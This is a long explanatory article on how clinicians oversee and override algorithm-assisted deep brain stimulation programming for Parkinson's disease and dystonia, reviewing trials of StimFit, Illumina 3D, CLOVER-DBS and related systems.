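# Clinician oversight and override of AI-assisted deep brain stimulation

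## How brain stimulation is programmed, and where algorithms enter

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses an implanted device to send electrical pulses into a small region deep in the brain. Clinicians have used it since the 1990s, chiefly for Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder that causes slowness, stiffness, tremor and trouble with walking and balance. They also use it for some people with essential tremor or dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions). The Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart explained to Hannon (2026), in *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's*, that the brain's movement circuits fall into an abnormal rhythm in Parkinson's disease and that stimulation reduces that rhythm.

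The hardware, described in *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of substance use disorders*, is fairly simple. A surgeon places a thin lead, with several electrode contacts at its tip, in the target. A wire runs from the lead under the scalp and the skin of the neck to a battery-powered pulse generator under the skin of the chest. The lead stays in place after the operation, and Koeglsperger, Palleis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* that programming is then the only factor anyone can still modify, and that it matters most when the lead is at the edge of its target.

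Programming means choosing which contacts carry current and setting the amplitude of the pulses (strength, usually in milliamperes), their frequency and their width. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by clinicians and engineers from universities and device companies, treats these choices together as the *dose*. By its definition, two devices that deliver the same dose to the same tissue affect the body in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on whether a neurologist or a program picked the setting.

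### Testing the contacts

Programming usually starts with a "monopolar review", in which the clinician turns on one contact at a time, with the case of the pulse generator as the opposite pole. According to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, clinicians usually hold the frequency at 130 Hz and the pulse width at 60 microseconds and raise the amplitude in steps of half a milliampere. At each step they can check for rigidity by bending and straightening the patient's wrist. Rigidity is the most useful sign because it responds within seconds and depends less than other signs on how tired or cooperative the patient is.

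For each contact, the clinician looks for the lowest amplitude that helps and the lowest that causes an unwanted effect. The difference between them is the therapeutic window. If stiffness eases at 1.5 mA and speech begins to slur at 3.5 mA, the window is 2 mA wide. A contact with a wider window would be a better choice for long-term use. In the study *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts*, experienced neurologists followed this procedure within a week of surgery and again one to three months later, and never went above 5 or 6 mA. They did not always test every contact. In one of the study's two patient groups, the number tested ranged from 3 to 20, with a median of 8.

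Older leads have ring-shaped contacts that spread current in all directions. Directional leads split some of the rings into segments so that a clinician can steer current towards the target and away from a neighbouring structure. A common design has eight contacts in four rows: a ring, two rows of three segments, and another ring. For *Walking Speed Reliably Measures Clinically Significant Changes in Gait*, a clinician tested ten single-site configurations on such a lead, which is still few enough for one person to work through. They were the two rings, the six segments, and each row of three segments acting together as one ring.

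The trouble starts when the generator can divide current among the contacts. Roediger (2021), in work on StimFit, a program whose computed setting a clinician checks before use, noted that current can be split in steps of 1% over eight contacts, and put the number of possible divisions above 10¹⁰. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. It is the number of ways to share 100 identical units among eight recipients:

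C(107, 7) = 26,075,972,546, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

Testing all these settings at one minute each would take about 50,000 years. That count covers only one amplitude, one frequency and one pulse width, and it excludes every setting that uses a second contact as the positive pole. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review by Souei, Rehman and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰ configurations for directional leads.

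These figures probably overstate the practical problem. Two settings that differ by 1% of the current on one contact will usually feel identical to the patient, and a clinician who knows where the lead sits can ignore a large share of the possible settings. But the clinician can establish only that a setting is good, not that it is the best available. When a program proposes an unexpected setting, the clinician can try it on the patient but has no complete set of test results to compare it with.

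### Three jobs for software

Software can help with surgical planning and lead placement as well as programming, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) covers all three uses. Once stimulation is under way, software can recommend a setting, adjust the stimulation directly, or revise the rule for adjusting it, and the clinician's chance to refuse is different in each case.

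Recommending settings is the most familiar of these. A program uses the lead's position to model how far the current will spread, then searches for settings that cover the target while sparing regions linked to side effects. The settings have no effect on the patient until a person applies them. The device maker Boston Scientific has been developing one such algorithm, Illumina 3D. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes its proposals as a starting point for the clinician's own exploration, and the company was still running a clinical study of it at the time.

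A controller, by contrast, changes stimulation without anyone approving each change. Conventional (continuous) DBS runs at fixed settings until someone changes them. In adaptive DBS, the implant also records the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of many neurons near the electrode. It measures the strength of that signal at roughly 13 to 30 Hz, known as beta power, which tends to rise with slowness and stiffness. The controller compares this measurement with a target and raises or lowers the stimulation amplitude within limits the clinician has chosen. Marks and colleagues liken this to a home thermostat.

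The earliest controllers used one threshold and raised or lowered stimulation when beta power crossed it. Some later designs use an upper and a lower threshold, which reduces needless switching, and others scale the amplitude in proportion to the signal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, and Medtronic's BrainSense system now offers it within preset limits.

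All of this depends on a very faint brain signal, about one microvolt. The heartbeat produces electrical interference in the same frequency band, and the stimulation pulses can overwhelm the amplifier. A controller can therefore respond to these artifacts rather than to brain activity, even when it follows its rule exactly.

Developers retrain the control rule on an outside computer because implants have little memory and computing power. They collect recordings over a long enough period to capture daily cycles and rare symptoms, attach labels such as "asleep" or "awake", and fit new parameters. They can then test the result on a simulated patient before loading it into the implant, a step that Marks and colleagues consider useful for safety but not mandatory. One reason to retrain is that a controller's accuracy can decline as the disease progresses and the tissue around the electrode changes.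 Marks and colleagues describe an architecture for NeuroPace's epilepsy implant in which researchers could use data from many patients to revise the control policy and send it back to individual devices. After such an update, the clinician's amplitude limits might look unchanged even though the implant responds differently to the same brain signal.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers usually call devices "open-loop" or "closed-loop". Marks and colleagues prefer "manual" and "automated" loops because those words describe how involved people are. In a manual loop, the human makes every change and is *in* the loop. When the loop is automated, the device makes the changes, and the human who sets it up and monitors it is *on* the loop.

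| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes stimulation | The clinician or nurse, or the patient within a preset range | The device |
| What the clinician chooses | The exact contacts, amplitude, frequency and pulse width | Starting settings, the signal to follow and its target, the limits, the control rule and the fallback mode |
| What the clinician does later | Examines the patient at visits and reprograms by hand | Checks logs and alerts, sees the patient regularly, and steps in if automatic control stops or the patient needs a different approach |
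| What the patient can do | Turn stimulation on or off and alter its intensity within the preset range | Depending on the device, switch programs, fine-tune the amplitude or make an emergency stop |

Software that only recommends settings keeps a human in the loop, however sophisticated its calculations, because a person still has to apply them. Adaptive DBS adjusts stimulation automatically, even when its rule is a single threshold, so the human is "on the loop", supervising the system without approving each change.

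The fallback mode is a safe state that the device enters when it cannot determine whether its adjustments are appropriate, for instance because interference has obscured the signal. In Parkinson's disease, the device often returns to continuous stimulation. In other cases, it may switch stimulation off or hand control back to a person. It should stay in that state until its logs show that the fault has cleared. The clinician has to choose the fallback setting beforehand and know how it will affect the patient, who may be at home when it starts.

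Marks and colleagues argue that automation may reduce how often clinicians intervene but "does not reduce the level of responsibility" they carry. The clinical team still configures the sensor, selects the signal, sets the limits and watches for alerts. However, each decision covers more than it does in a manual loop, where the clinician approves a single setting such as 2.5 mA. A clinician who lets an automated loop deliver anything from 1.5 to 3.5 mA has approved every value in that range, in whatever order the controller delivers them, until the next review. To approve a range sensibly, the clinician needs to understand how the controller behaves, including how it fails. The tutorial repeats the FDA's warnings about complacency, loss of situational awareness, skill degradation and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking).

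This argument concerns what clinicians ought to do, and several of the people making it work for manufacturers. It is not evidence that clinics have time to read the logs, or that the logs contain what clinicians would need. There is also some tension in the position, because clinicians who adjust stimulation less often get less practice at judging whether a device is adjusting it well.

### Closed-loop control is not automatically AI

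A closed-loop device can follow a fixed rule, such as "if beta power stays above this value, raise the amplitude", without any machine learning (ML). Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, write that closed-loop devices in general "may or may not contain adaptive ML", and that automated signal processing does not need it. Machine learning is involved if, for example, a model trained on past recordings replaces the threshold, or a program uses such recordings to work out what the threshold should be. In the second case, the implant still runs a fixed rule.

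Marks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the neuromodulation devices then available had no embedded AI. The group included authors from Medtronic and the spinal-stimulator company Saluda Medical, who were well placed to know. This still appears to be true of DBS implants in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list shows no DBS implant among its decisions from March to September 2025. That is weak support, because the agency compiles the list mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive.

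There is clearer evidence of AI products that are used alongside the implant. Shapiro, in *FDA clears brain mapping tool for neuromodulation therapies*, reported that the FDA had cleared Bullsai Identify, which uses AI to map a patient's brain for doctors planning DBS and similar treatments. Eydis (2026), in *Biotronik Neuro debuts AI for spinal cord stimulation patients*, described software for a related pain treatment that uses data from the stimulation system to identify patients who may need extra support. Neither product is described as controlling the current.

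### How far the research has come

Souei and colleagues reviewed 239 studies of AI in DBS for movement disorders, published between 2000 and April 2025, and rated each on a nine-level scale of technology readiness. They placed 86.2% of the studies at levels 2 to 4, where level 4 means a proof of concept on existing clinical data with internal testing only. They placed the other 13.8% at levels 5 and 6, where level 6 means evaluation on newly collected data with clinicians involved. No study reached level 7, which means a pilot deployment.

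The studies that involved people were mostly small, with a median of 20 participants. Only 6.27% of all the studies included a prospective evaluation (5.4% according to another passage of the review), and 5.02% mentioned regulation. About half discussed how the system might fit into clinical work, but just 2.5% considered how to manage a model over its lifetime, which includes locking it, tracking versions and retraining it.

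These percentages cover more than many readers would expect, because the review counts rule-based and fuzzy-logic systems as AI alongside machine learning. The review also rates publications rather than products, which is why it can place nothing at level 7 even though there is an approved adaptive stimulator and a cleared brain-mapping tool. The ratings may be too low, because Souei and colleagues chose the lower level whenever a study was unclear and acknowledge that they may have missed later clinical trials that were not described as AI research.

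The scarcity of independent testing is harder to justify, since only 5.86% of the studies tried their system on patients from a different institution. In those tests, programs that selected electrode contacts kept an accuracy of 96–100%, while models that predicted how well patients would respond to DBS fell from 0.87–0.88 to 0.76–0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the 27 programming studies included such a test, compared with two of the 73 studies on adaptive stimulation, where a controller may act many times between clinic visits.

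## StimFit: a computed setting that a clinician checks before use

StimFit is one of the few DBS programming algorithms that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. A group led from the Charité hospital in Berlin developed it for people with Parkinson's disease whose electrodes are in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for DBS. It uses the electrode's position to recommend how much current each contact should carry. It keeps the frequency at 130 Hz and the pulse width at 60 microseconds, which are the usual values and the only ones in its training data.

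### From two scans to a setting

To locate the electrode, Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2021), in *StimFit*, first used a software toolbox called Lead-DBS to align an MRI scan from before the operation with a CT scan from after it. They then mapped both onto a standard brain so they could compare positions across patients. The metal of the lead distorts the CT image in a characteristic way, and the software uses that distortion to work out the lead's path and rotation. The researchers inspected every step and corrected it by hand where necessary before StimFit computed anything.

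The next task is to model the electric field around the lead. The software calculates the field that 1 mA would produce at each contact. It has to do this only once, because doubling the current doubles the field and the fields from several contacts simply add up. If Eᵢ is the field from 1 mA at contact i, and xᵢ is the current there in milliamperes, the field for any setting on an eight-contact lead is:

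E(x) = x₁E₁ + x₂E₂ + … + x₈E₈

This is a simplification, since the model treats all brain tissue as equally conductive.

StimFit relates the electric field directly to what clinicians observed in earlier patients, without first estimating which nerve fibres the field activates, as many programs do. Its training data cover 612 settings from monopolar reviews of 31 patients in Cologne, in which clinicians raised the current in steps of 1 mA and rated stiffness, slowness and tremor at each step. The researchers divided the area around the target into 125,000 points and considered up to 26 field directions at each point. For each direction at each point, they fitted one statistical model of improvement and another of side effects. StimFit combines these local predictions into overall estimates of improvement and side effects.

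The benefit model did moderately well on new patients. Nineteen people in Berlin had each tried two settings, and the model explained 28% of the variance in how much better one worked than the other. The side-effect model has less support. It scored 0.84 within the training data (chance is 0.5), but the researchers could not test it on the Berlin patients because none of their long-term settings caused lasting side effects.

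The last task is the search, which is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise B(x)

subject to P(x) ≤ c, xᵢ ≤ m for every contact, and x₁ + … + x₈ ≤ M

Here B(x) is the predicted improvement and P(x) is the predicted probability of a side effect. The clinician chooses the cap, c, and m and M are the implant's limits on the current per contact and in total. StimFit first simulates 200 settings that each use a single contact. It discards those above the cap and keeps the best remaining setting for each contact as a starting point. It then shifts current among the contacts in small steps until the predicted improvement stops rising appreciably. Using several starting points makes the search less likely to end at a setting better than its near neighbours but not the best overall.

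A clinician can also change what B(x) measures by giving more weight to tremor or to slowness and stiffness. Both choices shape the recommendation before anyone sees it. With a cap of 20%, StimFit can propose a setting with a one-in-five predicted risk of a side effect, so someone has to watch the patient when the setting is first applied.

### The Charité trial

Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2022) compared StimFit's settings with expert settings in 35 patients in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location*. The experts had had plenty of time to choose their settings. On average, the patients were 20 months past surgery, had spent 28 days in DBS-related care at specialised clinics, and had kept the same setting for nearly seven months.

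Each patient came in after a night without medication and received both settings in random order. A rater scored their movement after 45 minutes without stimulation, then after about 45 minutes on each setting. The scores used the MDS-UPDRS-III, the standard clinician-rated scale of movement symptoms, where a higher score is worse. Neither the patients nor the rater knew the order of the settings. This blinding mattered because the rater, Jan Roediger, was StimFit's lead developer. It seems to have worked for the patients, since 19 of 34 guessed the order correctly, about what chance would produce.

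The mean score was 47.3 without stimulation, 24.7 with the expert settings and 26.3 with StimFit. The difference between the two settings was −1.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 0.9), where a negative number favours the experts. The researchers had set a margin of 5 points in advance, based on earlier work on the smallest difference that matters clinically. The whole interval lies above −5, so the trial established non-inferiority. This means that StimFit's settings were not worse on average by as much as 5 points, which is a weaker finding than equality because StimFit could still be 4 points worse on average and produce this result.

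The average difference is also a poor guide to how the next patient will respond. The differences had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If they followed a bell curve, about three patients in ten scored at least 5 points worse on StimFit's setting, and about one in six at least 5 points better. Some of that spread is ordinary variation between ratings, but a clinician would still need to test the setting on each patient.

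The trial could not show that StimFit saves time, either. Computing the settings took about two hours and twenty minutes per patient, plus five minutes for a visual check of the electrode's position. The experts had done their programming before the trial began, and there was no exact record of how long it took.

### What people chose and corrected

Before the scored part of the visit, staff switched on StimFit's setting and looked for side effects. Six patients (17%) had them: muscle contractions in two, slurred speech in two and vertigo in two. Staff lowered the amplitude until the problem stopped, by 0.41 mA on average and by 0.7 mA at most. The score of 26.3 therefore reflects StimFit's settings after staff corrected them for these six patients, whose original settings nobody scored.

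The 17% is a share of patients, whereas StimFit applies the 20% cap to each electrode, and each patient had two. If both settings were at the cap and the risks were independent, 36% of patients (1 − 0.8²) would have had a side effect. The model may have overestimated the immediate risk, although six cases are too few to be sure.

The amplitudes were a clearer problem, because the cap worked much like a single amplitude limit for everyone. With the cap at 20%, all of StimFit's initial amplitudes fell between 2.3 and 2.5 mA, while the experts' amplitudes varied widely around a mean of 2.6 mA. Roediger and colleagues concluded that the predicted risk depended mainly on amplitude and only slightly on the electrode's position, and that the side-effect model needed improvement.

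The cap was 50% for the first four patients. The paper's main text gives no reason for the change and refers readers to the appendix. These four patients returned for a second visit after a final software patch, and the researchers excluded the data from their first visits. The looser cap may have allowed too many side effects, but that is a guess. It is also unclear which cap applied at the second visit. Amplitudes confined to 2.3–2.5 mA would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 mA at most, but the standard deviation for StimFit's settings was 0.3 mA, so the analysis probably included some settings from the 50% cap.

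The researchers deliberately left tremor out of the optimisation to see what imaging alone could achieve, without adjusting the goal for each patient. There was already reason to expect weaker tremor control, because Roediger and colleagues had found in 2021 that the best site for treating tremor was about 2 mm from the best site for slowness and stiffness. In the trial, tremor improved by 62% with StimFit and 70% with the expert settings, and it was the only group of symptoms with a statistically significant difference.

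Patients were more satisfied with the expert settings, which they rated an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100, than with StimFit's, which they rated 55. Of the 34 who gave ratings, 23 preferred the expert setting, eight preferred StimFit's and three rated them equally. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for tremor, though they chose that analysis after seeing the results. A clinician might have spotted the returning tremor and changed the setting, but the trial's procedure provided for corrections only when stimulation caused a side effect, not when it failed to control a symptom.

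The initial check also missed effects that took longer to appear. Three patients developed dyskinesias (involuntary movements) on StimFit's setting, and two of these cases were severe enough that they might have affected the ratings. Two patients also had dyskinesias on the expert settings, without any effect on the ratings. Roediger and colleagues suggest that these movements could be a sign of effective stimulation, in which case the patient might need less medication rather than a different setting. A short test without medication can't show whether to change the medication or the setting.

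### From computed setting to release

Roediger and colleagues wrote that "clinical supervision will still be mandatory", but their trial included only part of the supervision a clinic would need. They do not describe a treating clinician formally accepting the setting.

| Step | In the trial | What a clinic would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | Staff inspected the electrode's reconstructed position and measured the electrical impedance of the contacts | Someone with the authority to reject a poor reconstruction, and a rule for patients with unusual anatomy |
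| Set the goal and the cap | The protocol left out tremor and used a 20% cap, or 50% for the first four patients | A choice for each patient, with the reason on record |
| Activate under supervision | Staff loaded the setting as a separate program and watched for immediate side effects | A longer check that includes the patient's usual medication |
| Correct | Staff lowered the amplitude until side effects stopped | The option to recompute with a different goal or cap, adjust the setting by hand, or reject it |
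| Release | No release step: the visit ended after the patients rated both settings | A decision to send the patient home, a way back to the old setting, and a date for review |

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested StimFit itself on new patients, but work on related methods offers some evidence about release, the step missing from the Charité trial. Umemura, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease*, tested Boston Scientific's Illumina 3D in 13 patients who were already stable on settings that experts had programmed by hand using brain images. The software redistributed the current but was meant to keep the amplitude the same. Patients who felt clearly worse returned to the expert setting after a one-hour assessment. The others went home with both programs on their remote control and could switch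 between them freely.

In the first round, four patients switched back to the expert setting at the clinic, and eight of the other nine switched back within a week. The remaining patient kept the computed setting because it improved speech. In the second round, the researchers gave the software different regions to avoid. Three patients switched back at the clinic, and the other ten within two weeks.

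This was hard to predict from the one-hour scores. They worsened by about three points in each round, and neither change was statistically significant. The averages also do not reflect one serious reaction. A 71-year-old man gradually became stiff and unable to move while sitting in the waiting area, and his score rose from 20 to 42. He recovered promptly once the team restored his old setting.

The study was a hard test for the software because the patients were already doing well on the expert settings, and there is no sign that the researchers concealed which program was running. The computed settings also focused the current more tightly, so they might have needed a higher amplitude to reach the same amount of tissue. Even so, most of the reversals happened after patients had passed the check at the clinic. Patients could switch back themselves because the old program was still on the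 remote.

*Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (Brandt, Piotrowsky et al., 2025) describes a trial in Cologne that includes this kind of reversal in its protocol. The protocol calls for 30 patients to spend a week on each of two programs, one with contacts chosen from images by a written rule and one with contacts chosen by testing. Patients adjust the amplitude themselves for the first three days and then leave it unchanged for three. Their established program stays on the remote as a rescue option, and staff phone them between visits. The trial excludes people who cannot reliably operate the remote, so a clinic using the same safeguard would need another arrangement for them. The main outcome is which week the patient preferred.

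*Automated Image Guided Programming Algorithm Supports Clinicians during DBS Programming* describes a multicentre study that also includes longer follow-up. The study had enrolled 15 patients and was comparing computed settings with standard care, both in short-term tests and over time using motor diaries.

A clinic would also need to record how much of a recommendation it applied. *Digital Health Technology Demonstrates Efficacy of Algorithmic DBS Programming* (Acharyya, Daley and colleagues, 2025) reports that three patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus moved better on an algorithm's settings than with stimulation off. A fourth patient, with electrodes in a different target, did not improve, but had received only 40% of the suggested current. Without that percentage, the result would look like a failure of the recommended setting.

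StimFit still lacks some of the rules for this sequence. In an interview for ReTune, the research consortium behind the trial, Roediger described it as scientific software that would need regulatory approval before clinical use (*StimFit algorithm may increase efficiency of DBS*). Researchers still had to work out how to adjust medication alongside the stimulation, how many computed settings to try in one patient, and what to do if the result was unsatisfactory.

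## When the algorithm and the expert choose different settings

In the Charité trial, StimFit's settings and the experts' settings gave similar results on average, but some patients did clearly better on one than the other. When a program suggests an unexpected setting, the clinician has to work out whether the suggestion is wrong, the expert has missed something, or both settings would work. Some of the most direct evidence on this question comes from CLOVER-DBS, a program that finds settings by testing them on the patient.

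### How CLOVER-DBS searches

CLOVER-DBS proposes a setting, a person programs it into the implant, and a clinician or a motion sensor scores the patient's symptoms. The software uses that score to choose the next setting. A person takes part in every cycle, although the software's full name includes the words "closed loop".

*Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients* (Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues, 2022) tested an algorithm that treats each setting as a point on a map, with amplitude on one axis and height along the lead on the other. The software starts with three fixed points and uses their scores to estimate the effect everywhere else on the map. Early in the search it tends to propose points far from those already tested, and later it concentrates on the most promising region. It stops when its next proposal is very close to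 a setting the patient has already tried.

If the best height has segmented contacts, a second search begins with four more fixed points, and the map uses direction around the lead instead of height. Any side effect limits the amplitude in that region. Staff wait at least 30 seconds after each change before scoring, and they program one side of the brain at a time with the other side switched off. As in StimFit, the frequency and pulse width stay at their usual values.

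A clinician can look at the map of scores, but the rule for choosing the next point is proprietary. Boston Scientific, which makes the lead, controls access to the study data and employed two of the six authors.

### Similar relief from different tissue

Gülke and colleagues tried the program in ten people with Parkinson's disease in Hamburg who were already doing well on settings chosen by experts. The search took a median of 37 settings and 1.7 hours per patient, covering both sides of the brain. In 15 of the 20 hemispheres, the program had found the best setting before the search ended, so a clinician could sometimes have stopped sooner.

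The patients then received the algorithm's settings and the experts' settings in random order, without medication, and neither they nor the examiner knew which settings were in use. After 30 minutes on each, the median improvement in the UPDRS III was 69.8% with the algorithm's settings and 66.2% with the experts'. The median difference of 2 points was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a modest difference.

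The researchers also modelled the volume of tissue that each setting would activate, and compared the two volumes with the Jaccard index:

J = volume activated by both settings ÷ volume activated by at least one of them

An index of 1 means the volumes are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. Suppose two settings each activate 100 mm³ and have 46 mm³ in common. Together they cover 154 mm³, so the index is 46 ÷ 154, or about 0.3, which was the median in the study. Gülke and colleagues call this little overlap, though in the example each setting shares nearly half its volume with the other.

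A low index can reflect a difference in the size of the stimulated volumes rather than their location. A 30 mm³ volume entirely inside a 100 mm³ volume scores 0.3. Gülke and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the choice of contacts, because the amplitudes did not differ significantly on average. But their list of settings shows amplitudes more than 1 mA apart in 9 of the 20 hemispheres, sometimes higher for the expert and sometimes for the algorithm, so size probably contributed too.

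Settings that activated more similar tissue did not produce significantly more similar scores (r = 0.20, p = 0.40). A different setting is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an error. Several settings may relieve the same patient about equally well, and an expert who finds a good one has no reason to keep looking for the one a program would choose.

A larger dataset does suggest a weak link between agreement and outcome. *Deep brain stimulation of symptom-specific networks in Parkinson's disease* (Rajamani, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes Cleartune, a program that chooses settings according to which nerve pathways they would stimulate. Among 93 patients whose data were not used to build the model, those whose clinical settings were closer to Cleartune's tended to have improved more (R = 0.23). The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in improvement between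 patients. It may also partly reflect surgery, because a well-placed lead could both improve the outcome and make the best contact obvious to both the clinician and the program. On this evidence, a mismatch is a reason to review the settings but does little to show whether the clinician or the program chose better ones.

### What a single score can miss

An earlier version of the program showed that two settings could look similar when they were not. *CLOVER-DBS* (Wenzel, Roediger and colleagues, 2021) studied 23 patients in Berlin and Hamburg. The algorithm received only one score for symptoms, taken from a sensor on the patient's finger and usually measuring the speed or size of a repeated movement such as finger tapping. A clinician also rated stiffness at each step, but the algorithm did not receive that rating.

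The algorithm's task was to improve the sensor score, which improved by a median of 38% with its settings and 30% with the experts'. The experts' settings did better on the fuller clinical examination, with a median UPDRS III score of 21 compared with 25 for the algorithm's (lower is better). The team had gone through six versions of the software, and among the eight analysed patients who had the latest one, the difference in total scores was smaller (23 versus 25) and not significant.

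Even the clinical scale seems to have missed some advantages of the expert setting. In most patients, an examiner who did not know which setting was running saw improvements under the expert setting, such as better overall walking or slightly less slowness, that were too small to change any item on the scale. Brain images gave some support to this impression, as 89% of the contacts that the experts used lay inside the subthalamic nucleus or at its border, compared with 70% of the algorithm's. When patients and physicians chose a setting to go home with, only three patients took the algorithm's, and one of them reported a lasting benefit.

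Gülke and colleagues thought that the single measure of slowness might be to blame, so they replaced it with a score that combined up to four symptoms on each side. Typically, a clinician rated two of them and the sensor rated one. Each symptom's weight depended on how severe it was without treatment and how much it improved with the patient's existing DBS setting. The exact method is proprietary, but the paper gives three examples, and all of them fit this formula:

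weight = (score off − score on)² ÷ (4 × score off)

A symptom that falls from 4 to 0 has a weight of 1, one that falls from 2 to 0 has a weight of 0.5, and one that falls from 2 to 1 has a weight of 0.125. If a patient's stiffness, finger tapping and tremor improved by these amounts, in that order, stiffness would make up 62% of the combined score, tapping 31% and tremor 8%. One point of stiffness would count as much as eight points of tremor, even though the scale only goes up to 4. A patient who is bothered most by tremor could reasonably reject the setting with the best combined score.

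The weighting is also awkward because the "score on" comes from the expert's setting. A symptom that the expert failed to relieve therefore gets little or no weight, even though a second opinion may help most with that symptom. A newly implanted patient would have no such score, so the weights would have to come from another source.

Choosing one setting for several symptoms also requires compromises between them. In 19 of the 20 hemispheres, the setting with the best combined score differed from the best settings for individual symptoms. The median improvement in sensor-rated tremor at rest was 99% with the expert settings and 60% with the algorithm's, although neither improvement was statistically significant in this small group.

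It is hard to tell whether the new score solved the original problem. It tracked the total UPDRS III score very closely (r = 0.95, compared with 0.78 for stiffness alone), but in the earlier study that scale had not reflected what the examiner saw. The later study reported scale and sensor scores but not an examiner's overall impression. The two studies also enrolled different patients, so the better result in Hamburg may not be due to the combined score.

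### Trying both settings in dystonia

Disagreements are harder to settle in dystonia because symptoms may take weeks or months to respond to a new setting. *DIPS (Dystonia Image-based Programming of Stimulation)* (Lange, Roothans and colleagues, 2021) sets out a trial that tests each setting for longer. The trial is for patients who had electrodes implanted in the internal globus pallidus, the usual target for dystonia, more than six months earlier.

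The program proposes settings using a map of where stimulation helped more than 80 earlier patients. It considers four heights on each lead and nine amplitudes, from 1.5 to 5.5 mA in steps of 0.5 mA, which gives 36 settings per side and 1,296 combinations for both sides. The amplitude limits are about two standard deviations either side of the earlier patients' average. The program excludes unusually high amplitudes and settings that overlap too little with the map. A DBS expert then checks the proposal for plausibility and safety before storing it on the implant, with an alternative for each side in case of side effects.

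An expert also programs the stimulator in the usual way. The patient spends four weeks on each program in random order, without knowing which is active. Staff watch for side effects for about half an hour after each switch and telephone a week later. Outside specialists rate the severity of the dystonia without knowing which program was running. At the end, the patient decides which program to keep, so the choice can reflect things the rating scale leaves out.

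For the trial's main result, the computer's program succeeds in a patient if symptoms, measured as a percentage of their severity before surgery, are no more than 5 percentage points worse than on the expert's program. For example, if 44% of the original severity remains on the computer's program and 40% on the expert's, that counts as a success. Lange and colleagues planned for 40 patients and said a success rate of about 50% would justify an equivalence trial. That benchmark is more lenient than it looks, because with the 5-point allowance, a computer program as good as the expert's would succeed in more than half of patients. A 50% success rate would mean the computer's program was typically about 5 points worse.

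DIPS does not appear to have any published results yet. A copy of its registry record, *Dystonia Image-based Programming of Stimulation*, was last updated in January 2025, when the trial was still recruiting and was expected to finish that September.

The same group ran a smaller feasibility study of its program, called C-SURF. According to the summary by ReTune (2023), dystonia symptoms fell by an average of 74.9% with the program's settings and 66.3% with the clinicians' settings. The program chose a different active contact from the clinicians on 13 of 20 leads, without increasing energy use or changing the side effects from stimulation.

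The 2026 review by Souei and colleagues gives this comparison as 74.9% versus 63.3%. The second figure looks like a copying error. The review cites the C-SURF study and gives the same p-value. An earlier conference report by Lange and Reich, in *C-SURF*, also has almost the same averages as ReTune's summary (74.98% and 66.35%). The computer's advantage was therefore 8.6 percentage points, not 11.6.

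The conference report also shows why the blinded trial is needed. The feasibility study was open-label, so patients and staff knew when the computer's setting was running. All patients switched from the established clinical setting to the computer's, and hopes for the new program could have inflated the results. Eight of the ten patients screened had completed the study by the time of the report. Patients were examined 14 days after the switch and interviewed by telephone at four months. Two weeks may be too short to show the full benefit of a new setting in dystonia, so the study could also have underestimated the computer's settings.

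### Searching within safe limits

A program that learns by testing may try a setting that harms the patient before it finds one that helps. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues tested a way to reduce that risk in 15 people with tremor, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor (*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, 2022). A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the software sent each test setting to the implant through a research link. Staff could override the software or shut off stimulation, so they were on the loop during the session, although the result was a fixed setting rather than adaptive stimulation.

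The method is called Bayesian optimisation. After each test, the software updates a statistical model that gives a predicted result for every untried setting, together with a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. It then chooses a setting that looks promising or that would teach it a lot. The score it tries to minimise is:

score = (tremor on this setting − tremor without stimulation) + side-effect penalty

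The penalty is 0 for no side effect, 1 for a mild one, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A setting that reduces tremor from 3 to 1 scores −2. With a mild side effect it scores −1, and with a moderate one it scores +2, which is worse than no stimulation.

For the first ten patients, a clinician set the highest amplitude that the program could try on each contact. In a second phase with seven patients, two of whom had also taken part in the first, the program had to find the limits itself, up to 5 V. It started at 1 V on each of four contacts and used a separate model to predict the severity of side effects on a scale from 0 to 3. It could try an amplitude only if the upper end of the predicted range was below 3 ("severe"). For example, if the prediction was 1.8 with a margin of 0.9, the upper end would be 2.7 and the program could try the setting, but a margin of 1.4 would raise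 the upper end to 3.2 and rule the setting out.

Sarikhani and colleagues added a limit on how far the amplitude could rise in one step. While the program was testing single contacts, the amplitude could rise by up to 1 V if the patient had felt no side effect and by up to 0.5 V after a mild one. After a moderate or severe side effect, it could not go any higher on that contact.

The automated settings reduced tremor about as much as the patients' usual ones, although patients and examiners knew which was active in the final comparison. The search tested an average of 15.1 settings when a clinician set the limits and 17.7 when the program determined them. A fixed grid of tests had needed 25.2 in an earlier study with different patients. Two patients had worse tremor control on the automated setting, probably because their tremor appeared in handwriting and drawing, which the program did not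 test and so could not optimise. The software used with the finger sensor in Berlin and Hamburg was also limited to optimising the symptoms it measured.

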